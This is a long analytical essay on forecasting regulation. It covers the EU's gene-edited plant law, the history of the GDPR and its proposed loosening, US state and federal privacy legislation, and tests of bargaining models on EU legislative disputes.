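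Newer gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, described in 2012, can alter a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. The result may be indistinguishable from a natural mutation. Breeders hoped that the old exemption for mutagenesis would cover such edits. A French farmers' union argued in court that it did not, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the EU. In January 2018 the court's advocate general, who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, took a view that many breeders read as favourable. In July the court ruled that the exemption covered only methods with a long record of safe use, so edited plants were subject to the full rules of 2001.

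Judges usually follow the advocate general's opinion, but here they did not, so a forecaster who relied on it would have been wrong. Forecasting the status quo was also hard, because there was no agreement on what the existing law was until the court ruled. After the ruling, path dependence implied that the strict rules would last a long time, and so far they have.

But the ruling also mobilised plant scientists and breeders, who objected that it put a tiny edit under heavier rules than a plant full of random mutations. Member states asked the European Commission for a study in November 2019. The Commission published it in April 2021 and proposed a new law in July 2023. Other countries were easing their rules for edited plants, and Regnault-Roger and colleagues counted about ten such varieties approved for sale in five countries, including the United States, Japan and China. The Brussels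 Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) reported that Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in December 2025. They adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026.

The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes the regulation's two categories of edited plants. Category 1 is for plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced. Once regulators verify that a plant qualifies, most of the rules on genetically modified organisms no longer apply to it. Seed bags must carry a label, and a public database will list the varieties. Category 2 is for plants with more extensive changes. These still need risk assessment and authorisation, and governments may ban their cultivation. A plant edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide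 always falls into category 2. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category, but accidental traces of category 1 plants will not count as a breach of the rules.

Most research on edited plants seems to involve the kind of change category 1 was designed for. In the database that Regnault-Roger and colleagues use, small targeted edits make up 92% of reported modifications, and 59 of more than 1,000 studies concern tolerance to weedkillers. These are counts of research projects, so they give only a rough idea of what companies will sell.

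Europe has so far been largely locked in to its old rules for crops that carry genes from other species. The directive of 2001 and the regulation of 2003 still govern these crops, and the new law leaves the basic requirements of both in place. Legislators took many edited plants out of the old category, which is close to the layering that Capoccia and Kelemen mention. Opponents of the old law never gathered a majority to repeal it, but they did gather one for a new group of products that faced little established opposition and could plausibly be described as different. This suggests that when a rule seems fixed, a forecaster should look for change in which products it covers.

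The new EU regulation is not yet secure. It entered into force on 16 July 2026, but edited plants remain under the old rules until 17 July 2028. On 2 September Slovakia's government decided to challenge it in court. Týden's *Fico* (2026) quoted the prime minister, Robert Fico, on possible health risks, and noted that Slovakia had already sued that spring over the EU's plan to end imports of Russian gas. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), the association of Austrian organic farmers, called on Austria, which had voted against the law, to support the case. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against modified food, reported in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* that a group led by a German organic plant breeder, Dottenfelder Bio-Saat, has filed a separate suit.

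The member state's suit is the greater threat. A member state can always ask the court to annul an EU law, while a private party must show that a general law like this one concerns it individually, which few manage. Neither suit automatically suspends the regulation, and such cases often take about two years, so a judgment might arrive close to the start date or after it. The Commission also has to adopt detailed rules on how regulators will verify category 1 plants, and the simpler route cannot work without them. It began collecting evidence for those rules on 31 August. Progress on the draft rules is probably a better early sign than the lawsuits of whether breeders will be able to use the simpler route on 17 July 2028.

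## Data protection law in Europe and the United States

Data protection laws limit how governments and companies may collect, use and share information about people. European countries began passing them in the 1970s, and since 2018 a single law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied across the EU. The United States has a growing number of state laws but no general federal one, although Congress has seemed close to passing one more than once. Data protection is a good test of path dependence because Europe has been building on its first laws for fifty years.

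### National authorities and the 1995 directive

The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970, when governments were moving tax and welfare records onto large computers. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, followed by West Germany in 1977 and France, Denmark, Norway and Austria in 1978. Most of these countries set up an independent authority to supervise the rules. In several of them, an organisation had to register its computer files on people or get a licence for them, and the authority could refuse to let the data leave the country. Britain did not pass a law until 1984, Belgium and Spain until 1992, and Italy until after the EU had legislated.

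For years the European Commission saw no need for a common data protection law, although the European Parliament kept asking for one. The political scientist Abraham Newman argues in *Protectors of Privacy* that the national data protection authorities changed the Commission's mind. In 1989 the French authority refused to let Fiat's French subsidiary send employee records to head office in Turin until Fiat agreed by contract to protect them, because Italy had no law that did so. European governments were then trying to remove the barriers between their markets by the end of 1992, and a company could hardly run one payroll or customer database for the whole market if a regulator in Paris could block the data from leaving France. The authorities used this as leverage. *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) quotes Newman as writing that they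 held European integration "hostage to their demands for greater protection within Europe". The Commission proposed a directive in 1990.

The order of events fits this explanation, since Parliament had been asking for a law since the 1970s and the Commission acted only after the authorities began blocking transfers. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the Commission was harmonising rules of every kind at about that time. The strict rules the Commission proposed are some evidence for the first explanation. If it had only wanted data to flow, it could have proposed the light rules that many companies preferred.

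The opening paragraphs of the European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995) call both for personal data to flow freely between member states and for safeguards for people's rights. The directive required every member state to have a data protection authority, but it no longer let one member state block transfers to another on privacy grounds. Rossi, following Newman, sees a paradox in the authorities becoming permanent while giving up the threat to block transfers, which had made them powerful. In 2000 the Commission let American companies import Europeans' data under an agreement called Safe Harbour, and in 2006 the EU required telecoms companies to store customers' records for at least six months. The authorities objected to both measures but could not stop them. The EU's Court of Justice later struck both down. The authorities kept more power over countries outside the EU. Schwartz (2013)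 attributes part of the EU's influence on privacy rules elsewhere to member states' power to block transfers to countries such as the United States.

Rossi's reading of Newman also leads to the prediction that, once every country had an authority and a common minimum standard, protection was unlikely to fall below the 1995 level unless somebody reopened the directive. The Commission reopened it in January 2012.

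### The GDPR on 1 January 2013

The Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation, which applies in every member state without needing national legislation. Companies would need explicit consent for much of the data they collected, and the authorities could fine them up to 2% of their worldwide turnover. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, had to agree on the text.

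Suppose a forecaster on 1 January 2013 asks whether the EU will adopt the regulation by the end of 2016 and, if it does, whether the maximum fine will be at least 2% of turnover. The maximum fine is an imperfect measure of strictness, since a law can combine high fines with loose duties, but it is unambiguous.

A lobbying campaign was already well under way. Erika Mann, who had sat in the European Parliament for fifteen years, led Facebook's team in Brussels. The American Chamber of Commerce's EU office had hinted that companies might invest elsewhere, and in December 2012 the US ambassador warned EU diplomats that the law would slow transatlantic trade. That month the government chairing the Council reported that several other governments found the proposed duties too detailed. But Jan Albrecht, the Green drafting the response of Parliament's civil liberties committee, wanted a strict law,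 and the Commission could withdraw the proposal if the other institutions weakened it too far.

| Forecast on 1 January 2013 | Adopted by end of 2016 | Brier score | Fine of at least 2%, if adopted | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10% | 0.81 | | |
| Usual fate of Commission proposals | 80% | 0.04 | | |
| Lobbying trend | 50% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Actors and mechanisms | 75% | 0.06 | 45% | 0.30 |

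The probabilities are illustrative. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 with a maximum fine of 4%, so the answer to both questions is yes. The status quo forecast, which is hard to beat in Congress, does worst here. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, whereas almost all EU laws start with the Commission, which consults widely first and seldom proposes something it expects to fail. A baseline therefore has to come from the record of the institution that will decide. On the fine, the actor forecast does better than the trend forecast but slightly worse than a forecast of 50%, because the actors were evenly matched.

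New evidence in the spring of 2013 would have made that forecast worse. Members of Parliament proposed 3,998 amendments, by Moulonguet's count. The political scientists Nikhil Kalyanpur and Abraham Newman report in Good Authority (2018) that some members had copied theirs directly from companies' position papers. The civil liberties committee postponed its vote until July at the earliest. In late May Albrecht said publicly that Parliament might weaken the existing law. On 6 June the justice commissioner, Viviane Reding, said she would not accept less protection than the 1995 directive provided, although the reform was meant to provide more. A forecaster could reasonably have lowered the 45% to 30%, which would have scored 0.49.

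### What the Snowden disclosures changed

The next day, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* published documents from Edward Snowden, who had worked for the US National Security Agency as a contractor, showing that the agency was collecting data from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and other companies. Rossi counted articles on internet privacy in leading newspapers of the EU's five largest countries from January 2012 to March 2014 and found that the disclosures tripled coverage. He explains their political effect with political scientist Pepper Culpepper's theory that politicians rely on companies' expertise when voters ignore an issue and look for other advice when voters start to care. The companies' alliance with the American government, which had helped them in Brussels, now counted against them. By July Reding was calling the reform "Europe's answer" to the surveillance programme, and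 conservative members of Parliament were asking for a clause against American spying. The civil liberties committee approved a strict text that October with one vote against, and in March 2014 the full Parliament backed it with 621 votes.

Two other studies find a similar effect. Laurer and Seidl (2020), in *Regulating the European data-driven economy*, use process tracing for the years before 2012 and find that existing data protection institutions strengthened advocates of a strict law within the Commission. For the years after, they map which actors made which arguments in public and conclude that the disclosures "saved" the law from dilution. Kalyanpur and Newman (2019), in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, argue that public attention particularly weakens foreign companies, because EU politicians do not want to appear controlled by outsiders.

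The evidence that Snowden's disclosures influenced Parliament is strong. The timing fits, and Albrecht told *Time* that the committee had accepted his stricter amendments in two hours, which was "a surprise for everybody". Such a sudden agreement would be hard to explain without the disclosures. However, Albrecht and Reding may have exaggerated how bad things were before then, because they were trying to rally support in the spring of 2013. Moulonguet also gives particular weight to the rapporteur (the member who drafts Parliament's position) and the lead committee, both of which were in place before the disclosures.

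Hildén (2019), in *The Politics of Datafication*, compared each institution's draft with lobbyists' position papers. Parliament moved towards the privacy advocates after June 2013, but public attention had no significant effect on the Council, which mostly sided with business. The final law resembled the Council's text more than Parliament's. Janciute also emphasises the national governments, which kept the right to set their own rules on many points.

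The maximum fine gives a rough idea of what would have passed without the disclosures. The Council wanted 2% of turnover, Parliament wanted 5%, and they settled on 4%, two-thirds of the way to Parliament's figure. If Parliament had kept the Commission's 2%, the maximum would presumably be 2%, half of what it is now. A weaker Parliament would have made less difference on provisions where the final text is close to the Council's.

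Even so, a law weaker than the 1995 directive was unlikely. Reding could have withdrawn the proposal, and the court could have struck down a very weak law because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, protects personal data. If the negotiations had collapsed, the directive would have stayed in force. Most likely, Europe would have had a regulation with the same structure, lower fines and more exceptions, perhaps a year or two later. Kalyanpur and Newman's conclusion in Good Authority that the GDPR would have been "far weaker" fits Parliament's position better than the law itself.

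Rossi also uses the case to argue against the view that Europeans regulate privacy strictly because of their history or culture. Parliament reversed its position between May and October 2013, while the culture stayed the same. He accepts that the disclosures had this effect only because many Europeans already cared about privacy. The culture would have given a forecaster reason to expect a large reaction to a privacy scandal, but not to expect the scandal itself.

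### California's ballot initiative

The first general privacy law in the United States began with a California ballot initiative, a route that most forecasters would not have watched. Californians can pass laws by popular vote, and in 2017 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, started a campaign to put a privacy law on the ballot. He spent about $3 million and collected more than 600,000 signatures. His proposal would have let people sue companies that broke the rules, and it would have been hard for the legislature to amend.

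Mactaggart offered to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed an acceptable law by 28 June 2018, the last day for taking it off the November ballot. Google, AT&T, Comcast and others had given money to defeat the initiative. They preferred the legislature's bill because it limited private lawsuits to data breaches and they could lobby to change it later. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and the governor signed it on the day of the deadline, a week after its text appeared. The year before, the same legislature had let a much narrower privacy bill for internet providers die. That record was a poor guide to what it would do in 2018 because, if it didn't pass its own law, voters could pass Mactaggart's.

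JD Supra's *On the Ninth Day of Data… State of the States* describes California's law as the precedent that prompted other states to act. The first state followed almost three years later, and many others came after it.

| Year | New general state privacy laws | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 1 |
| 2019 and 2020 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 | 3 |
| 2022 | 2 | 5 |
| 2023 | 7 | 12 |
| 2024 | 7 | 19 |
| 2025 | 0 | 19 |
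| 2026 | 4 | 23 |

The total of 23 comes from *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), published by a trade association of technology companies. Other sources, such as Byte Back (2026), count 24. The difference is probably Florida's 2023 law, which applies mainly to very large companies. JD Supra's *Data Privacy in 2026* omits laws of limited reach from its list. Extending the trend of 2023 and 2024 would have led to a forecast of about seven new laws in 2025, but there were none. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont then enacted laws in 2026, so a forecast that the pause would continue would also have been wrong.

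Most of these states modeled their laws on Virginia's rather than California's. Virginia's 2021 law gives people rights over their data but leaves enforcement to the attorney general and allows no private lawsuits, so legislators elsewhere could adopt it without a long fight with business. Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) notes that even the four laws of 2026 generally follow this model. A forecaster who knew in 2018 that early laws tend to shape later ones would still have wrongly picked California's law as the template. Some states may still depart from Virginia's model. WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Massachusetts House voted 146 to 0 for a bill that would ban the sale of precise location data and allow some private lawsuits.

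California, meanwhile, made its privacy law harder to undo. In 2020 voters approved a second initiative from Mactaggart, which created a state privacy agency and allows the legislature to amend the law only in ways that serve its purpose of protecting privacy.

### Congress since 2019

By 2019 many companies wanted a federal law to replace what they expected to become a patchwork of state laws, and in September that year 51 chief executives asked Congress to pass one. Every attempt has failed because of disputes over whether federal law should override stricter state laws and whether individuals, or only public officials, may sue companies that break the rules. Republicans and business groups generally support the override and oppose individual lawsuits, while Democrats generally oppose the override and support the lawsuits.

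| Year | Proposal | Override of state laws | Private lawsuits | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Rival Senate texts by Maria Cantwell (Democrat) and Roger Wicker (Republican) | Cantwell no, Wicker yes | Cantwell yes, Wicker no | No committee vote |
| 2022 | American Data Privacy and Protection Act | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, limited and delayed | House committee approval |
| 2024 | American Privacy Rights Act | Yes, broad | Yes | Committee session cancelled |
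| 2026 | SECURE Data Act | Yes, broad | No | Subcommittee hearing |

The 2022 bill came closest to passing because Republicans accepted some lawsuits and Democrats accepted an override of state law with exceptions. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022, with two California Democrats opposed, although Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, writes that it never left committee. The Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, also from California, objected that it protected Californians less well than their own law and never brought it to the floor. Cantwell, who by then chaired the Senate committee responsible, thought its enforcement was too weak.

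In 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, agreed on a new bill. House Republican leaders opposed it, partly because of the lawsuits it would allow, and civil rights groups withdrew their support after the drafters removed protections against discrimination. McMorris Rodgers cancelled the committee's session on the bill minutes before it was due to start.

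On the evening of the 2022 committee vote, a forecaster going by the 53 to 2 majority might have given the bill a 60% chance of becoming law before that Congress ended in early January. A forecaster who considered the actors might have given it a 50% chance of passing the House, where Pelosi controlled the floor, a 30% chance of then passing the Senate, where Cantwell chaired the relevant committee, and a 95% chance of the president's signature, or 14% overall. The status quo forecast, at the usual 4% for a bill, scores 0.002, the forecast based on actors 0.02 and the forecast based on the committee majority 0.36.

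The status quo forecast has been more accurate than the others in every Congress since 2019, but four cases are little evidence of how far to trust it. If the chance of a federal law in each Congress were 50%, the probability of four failures in a row would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the record is good evidence against the optimists. That probability would be 52% if the chance were 15%, and 81% if it were 5%. Four cases are too few to distinguish 15% from 5%, and a company deciding whether to prepare for a federal law might care about the difference. The analysis of actors is useful because it shows what would have to change for a law to pass. In 2022, having a Speaker from another state might have been enough.

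State laws can both help and hurt the chances of a federal one. Each new law raises costs for companies that operate nationally, and Jones repeats the industry's call for a single standard. But states also want to protect the laws they have passed. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer whom Quinlan interviewed, said that earlier bills failed partly because lawmakers from California and other states would not let Congress override their laws. European authorities had lobbied for the 1995 directive because it would raise other countries to their standard, whereas California's privacy agency lobbied against the 2022 bill, which would have lowered California's. American states also had no practical way to stop data at their borders, so companies could tolerate the differences between state laws. The dispute over whether federal law should override state law has since spread to AI.

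The current bill is further from a compromise than the 2022 bill was. At a June hearing covered in Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called its override "sweeping", and a witness from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, criticised the bill for allowing no private lawsuits. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of a general privacy law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small".

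### Loosening the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and the EU's rules on cookies and AI. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission expected the package to save €5 billion by 2029. The most important change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information that could identify somebody would not necessarily count. Because the GDPR applies only to personal data, this would have loosened every rule in it. The Commission also wanted to make it easier to train AI models on personal data.

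If the GDPR is locked in, its main features should survive even when the institution that wrote it wants to change them. So far its definition of personal data has survived. By February 2026 national governments were opposing the proposal to narrow it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, criticised the change in a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, White quotes the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The governments' agreed position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling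 av GDPR-regler* that the proposal had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. In 2013 the Council had been the institution most sympathetic to business, so its resistance is better evidence of lock-in than Parliament's would be.

The rest of the GDPR is less secure. The Council accepted new exceptions that would let companies use sensitive data, with safeguards, to train AI models and verify people's identity. It would also allow more cookies without consent. Rudl (2026), in the Netzpolitik article *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, sees this as weakening data protection in favour of AI training. Legislators took a similar approach in the EU's new law on gene-edited plants, keeping the old rules but exempting a new use. A forecast only that the GDPR would survive would have missed the change that matters most to AI companies.

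The AI part of the same package, which postponed AI Act duties that had not yet begun, became law in July 2026. The GDPR part was still waiting for Parliament's position in late October. A forecaster would expect this difference from path dependence, since companies and authorities had spent eight years applying the GDPR. But legislators also had a deadline for the AI part that they did not have for the GDPR part, because the AI Act duties were due to start in August.

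A forecaster in December 2026 might give an 85% chance that the definition of personal data will be unchanged at the end of 2027, and a 60% chance that the EU will have adopted some exception for AI training by then. Parliament's position is the next sign to watch. Parliament must agree on it before negotiations with the Council and the Commission can begin, and if Parliament also keeps the old definition, the Commission will be alone in wanting to change it.

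## Models of bargaining tested on European Union laws

Political scientists ran rival models on the same 162 disputes in the European Union and compared their errors, which is the closest thing to a tournament of actor-based forecasts of regulation.

### The dataset

*The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König, draws on 66 legislative proposals that the European Commission made while the EU had fifteen members. The researchers found 162 disputed points in these proposals and turned each into a scale from 0 to 100. On the GDPR's maximum fine, for example, the Council's 2% of turnover would be 0, Parliament's 5% would be 100, and the 4% in the final law would be 67. The seventeen actors were the fifteen governments, the Commission and the European Parliament. Experts who had followed the negotiations estimated the position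 each actor favoured on each scale and how much it cared about the dispute (its salience). The researchers measured each actor's power using either the voting rules in the treaties or the experts' estimates.

The researchers needed interviews because governments seldom vote against a law in the Council, even after opposing it for months. Bicchi and Arregui (2025) report in *Interview-based datasets for quantitative research on the Council of the EU* that the latest version of the dataset covers 141 proposals, 363 disputes and 494 interviews, with cases up to 2019. They warn that interviewers and experts both have biases, and that the margin of error in the answers can't be calculated, although the researchers checked the answers against official documents.

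The results are not strictly forecasts, because the outcomes were already in the dataset when the modellers tested their predictions. The researchers asked experts where each actor had stood at the start of the negotiations, but most of the interviews probably took place after the Council had decided or when a decision was close, so the evidence comes partly from memory. An expert who knows that Sweden got its way may recall Sweden's opening position as closer to the outcome than it was. Such errors would make any model based on positions look more accurate, but they do less damage to a comparison between the models because they would favour all of them.

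### The compromise model

The model that did best in the book is also one of the simplest. The compromise model predicts that the outcome will be the average of the actors' positions, weighted by power times salience:

predicted outcome = Σ (position × power × salience) / Σ (power × salience)

Suppose three actors hold positions 0, 60 and 100. Their powers are 30, 50 and 20, and their saliences are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying each actor's power by its salience gives weights of 15, 40 and 18. The weighted positions add up to 0 + 2,400 + 1,800 = 4,200, and dividing by the total weight of 73 gives a prediction of 57.5. The plain mean of the positions, which ignores power and salience, is 53.3. If the actor at 100 cared half as much, its weight would fall to 9 and the prediction to 51.6.

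The compromise model's formula, a weighted mean of the actors' positions, is close to what game theory predicts for negotiators who would rather accept almost any deal than none. In the Nash bargaining solution, the parties settle on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement. Suppose each actor loses D if there is no agreement, and an actor at position x loses (y − x)² from an outcome y. Its gain from a deal is then D − (y − x)². Raising each gain to the power of the actor's weight w, multiplying the gains together and taking the logarithm gives Σ w ln[D − (y − x)²]. When D is very large, this is almost exactly a constant minus Σ w(y − x)²/D, so it is largest when y is the weighted mean.

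Other models in the contest relied on the EU's formal rules about who proposes, who may amend and how many votes a law needs. Selck (2004), in *The Impact of Procedure*, calls them procedural models and explains that they seemed promising because government leaders had fought hard over voting weights at their 2000 summit in Nice, expecting the rules to affect which laws they would get.

In a simple procedural model, suppose the existing rule is at 0, the Commission wants 100, and the Council needs the vote of a government that wants 40. That government prefers anything between 0 and 80 to the existing rule, because 80 is as far from 40 as 0 is. The Commission therefore proposes 80, or slightly less, and the government accepts. An average of everyone's positions would leave out the Commission's advantage from proposing first.

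### The results

Achen (2009), in *Evaluating political decision-making models*, the chapter of the 2006 book that compares the models, argues that a fair test of a model is whether it beats a very simple baseline. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, reports that the compromise model typically missed by 17 to 27 points on the 100-point scale, depending on the voting rule and on Parliament's role. The plain mean of positions did just as well, and the procedural models did worse. Golub calls the compromise model a failure by Achen's standard.

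Whether an error of about 20 points is large depends on how the outcomes are spread. If they were spread evenly over the scale, always guessing 50 would miss by 25 points on average. If half of them were at 0 or 100 and the rest were spread evenly, the same guess would miss by 37.5. Laws often settle a dispute entirely in one side's favour, so the models probably beat a constant guess, though hardly by enough to help a company that needs to know what a particular clause will say.

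The contest scored predictions by absolute error, which also penalises models that average the actors' positions. Suppose the only options are to include a clause (100) or leave it out (0), and the actors who want it hold 70% of the weight. The compromise model predicts 70. If the stronger side wins such disputes 70% of the time, that prediction misses by 42 points on average, whereas always predicting 100 misses by only 30. The Brier score, which squares the errors, favours the 70% forecast, which scores 0.21 against 0.30 for the forecast of certainty (lower is better). The compromise model beat the procedural models despite this penalty on disputes with two options, so its advantage over them is probably real.

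Schneider, Finke and Bailer's *Bargaining power in the European Union* (2010) tested another set of bargaining models on the same 66 proposals. It drew on the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between power and luck, in which an actor may often get what it wants because it is strong or because it happens to want what most others want. The most accurate model took account of salience. Models that added the actors' resources, such as voting power, were less accurate on average, though they predicted the exact outcome relatively precisely. Bueno de Mesquita's *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011) gives the best model's average error as 19.5 points. Golub cautions that Schneider and colleagues filled in missing positions with estimates and never compared their models with the compromise model.

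A smaller comparison, covering 35 disputes over the EU's budget and deficit rules negotiated between 1997 and 2013, helps to explain why the procedural models failed. The compromise model again had the lowest average error, at 18.5 points, against 20.3 for the plain mean. A procedural model that treated the existing rule as a real alternative missed by 31.4 points on average, but a version that assumed everyone regarded failure as disastrous missed by only 20. That version came closer to the outcome than the compromise model in 18 disputes and was further away in 11. Its assumption is plausible for rules that governments wrote during the launch of the euro and the debt crisis. The researchers placed the existing rule at 0 in every dispute, and the average outcome was 59, so a status quo forecast would have missed by an average of 59 points.

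Procedural models are also more sensitive to errors in the data. In the example above, suppose an expert wrongly places the decisive government at 30 instead of 40. The procedural prediction falls from 80 to 60, whereas the mean of the seventeen positions moves by only 0.6 points. When the researchers randomly shifted some of the positions in the 35 disputes, they found that this alone would produce an average error of about 10 points in the procedural model, even if it described the negotiations perfectly. The equivalent error for the compromise model was about 3 points. The comparison therefore can't show that procedure is unimportant, but a forecaster with only rough estimates of everyone's positions should still average them.

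### How much does power matter?

Oddly, a forecaster gains nothing from knowing who is powerful. Part of the reason may be that the contest measured power badly. The usual measure, the Shapley-Shubik index, is based on how often an actor's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. If three members have 4, 3 and 2 votes and a proposal needs 5, any two of them can pass it, so the index gives each a third of the power. In the EU, the index rates large countries two or three times as high as small ones when the Council votes by qualified majority (then about five-sevenths of the weighted votes). Yet Golub notes that studies have repeatedly found that large countries do no better than small ones at getting outcomes close to their positions, and sometimes do worse. Expert ratings weren't much help either, because the experts disagreed widely. Fifteen of them rated each government's power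 from 0 to 100, and their ratings ranged from 0 to 95 for Luxembourg and from 0 to 80 for Austria.

Golub therefore searched for the power scores that would make the compromise model most accurate. Thomson and Madeleine Hosli had tried 1,681 combinations of scores for the Commission and Parliament alone. Trying every combination of 41 possible scores for all seventeen actors would take the fastest supercomputer nearly 100,000 years, so he used an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 100 sets of scores and calculates each set's average error. It then drops the worst sets, combines parts of the better ones, changes a few numbers at random and repeats these steps until the error stops falling. One search allowed any score from 0 to 100, and another kept each score within the range that the experts had given.

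| Procedure | Disputes | Error with formal voting power | Error with best scores in the experts' range | Error with best scores of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament consulted, qualified majority | 55 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 20.5 |
| Parliament consulted, unanimity | 39 | 17.3 | 15.3 | 10.8 |
| Parliament must agree, qualified majority | 56 | 27.3 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| Parliament must agree, unanimity | 12 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 6.1 |

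The average error over all 162 disputes falls from 22.9 points to 19.9 with scores in the experts' range and to 16.7 with unrestricted scores. A forecaster can learn little from these gains, because Golub chose the scores and measured the errors on the same disputes. With seventeen adjustable numbers, a good fit to the 12 disputes in the last row is almost guaranteed. A forecaster would have to choose the scores using some laws and test them on others.

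The scores are hard to believe. Where Parliament had to agree and the Council voted by qualified majority, the unrestricted search gave Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom no power and gave Sweden the maximum. Ireland dominated when Parliament had to agree but was powerless when Parliament was only consulted. Golub tested whether extreme positions, taking sides on fewer disputes, or chairing the Council could explain the pattern, and none did. He acknowledges that if only implausible scores can improve the predictions, the compromise model or the data may be at fault.

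Luck in Barry's sense is a simpler explanation. In the 35 budget disputes, governments whose positions were 20 points closer to the average got outcomes about 10 points closer to what they wanted, and voting power made no detectable difference. To predict how a country will fare, a forecaster should therefore consider how close its position is to the others' before counting its votes.

### Bueno de Mesquita's model and the 90% claim

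Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, built the best-known model for forecasting political decisions. His expected utility model uses the same inputs as the compromise model, which are position, salience and potential influence, but it adds a game in which actors threaten one another. For each pair, the computer works out whether A would gain by challenging B's position. If the dispute matters little to B, B will probably give in. Otherwise B resists, and A wins with a probability that depends on how much support each side can expect from everyone else. Writing S for B's salience, P for A's chance of winning and U for the value A puts on each result:

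value of challenging = (1 − S) × U(win) + S × [P × U(win) + (1 − P) × U(lose)]

If A does not challenge, matters either stay as they are, with probability Q, or change without any effort from A. The model sets Q at 0.5 and assumes that an actor who moves freely will move towards the middle, meaning the position of the median actor once influence and salience are taken into account. If B is on the far side of the middle from A, any such movement helps A:

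value of waiting = Q × U(no change) + (1 − Q) × U(B moves closer)

Suppose A values winning at 1, losing at 0, no change at 0.5 and a voluntary move by B at 0.7. If S is 0.8 and P is 0.6, challenging is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 and waiting is worth 0.60, so A challenges. If P were 0.4, challenging would be worth 0.52 and A would wait. The model makes these calculations for every pair of actors, from both sides, and predicts an outcome from the resulting demands and concessions.

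The 90% accuracy that enthusiasts often cite for Bueno de Mesquita's model comes from Stanley Feder, who evaluated it at the CIA, where it was called Policon. The figure covers more than 1,700 forecasts, but Bueno de Mesquita admits that its exact meaning "is not as clear as I would like", because most of the assessments did not explain how they measured accuracy. It also lacks a baseline, and for bills in Congress, always forecasting the status quo is right more than 90% of the time.

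Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, pointed out in 2002 that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green left out the rest of Feder's comparison. The model and the analysts both predicted the right direction about 90% of the time, but the model was exactly right about 60% of the time, twice as often as the analysts, and it was right when the two disagreed.

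The reply is fair but incomplete. If the model and the analysts were equally good at picking the direction, and the model was right whenever they disagreed, then they can hardly have disagreed about direction, so the model's advantage was in precision. That could help someone who knows a rule is coming but not how strict it will be. But Feder's comparison doesn't show where the precision came from. Asking analysts about each actor's position, influence and salience may produce better forecasts than asking them what will happen, whatever formula combines the answers. To test the game itself, a researcher would have to compare its forecasts with a simple average of the same inputs.

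The European contest included such a comparison. Across its 162 disputes, the expected utility model's predictions were off by 30.2 points on average, compared with 22.5 for a mean of the positions weighted only by salience. Bueno de Mesquita replies that the EU is the wrong place to test his model, which assumes that actors bargain under the risk of coercion. In the EU, the same governments meet year after year and can trade a concession on one law for help with another.

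### The 2011 model

His newer model lets actors make compromise offers as well as demands. At first, no actor knows whether a rival is a hawk, meaning it would rather impose costs than compromise, or whether it would fight back if coerced. Each actor starts with even odds on both questions and updates them by Bayes' theorem as the rounds go on. The model also needs a new input, resolve, which runs from 0 for an actor that will not compromise to 100 for one that wants a deal so badly that it will accept any outcome.

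Only nine EU disputes had expert scores for resolve. For the others, Bueno de Mesquita gave every actor a score of 50. The table shows average errors when all actors have equal influence.

| Disputes | 2011 model | Mean weighted by salience | Expected utility model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with resolve scores | 8.9 | 11.8 | 21.5 |
| The same 9, with resolve set to 50 | 22.2 | 11.8 | 21.5 |
| 37 in which the EU had no policy to fall back on | 16.9 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
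| 111 on new laws, not amendments | 23.4 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| All 162 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 30.2 |

The new model is the most accurate when it uses real resolve scores, with half of its errors below 7.7 points. Without those scores, it does much worse than a simple average on the same nine disputes. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the new information in the scores, though with only nine disputes it could be chance. If the experts scored resolve after the negotiations, they may have rated actors as flexible because they gave way, and the scores would then partly reflect the outcome.

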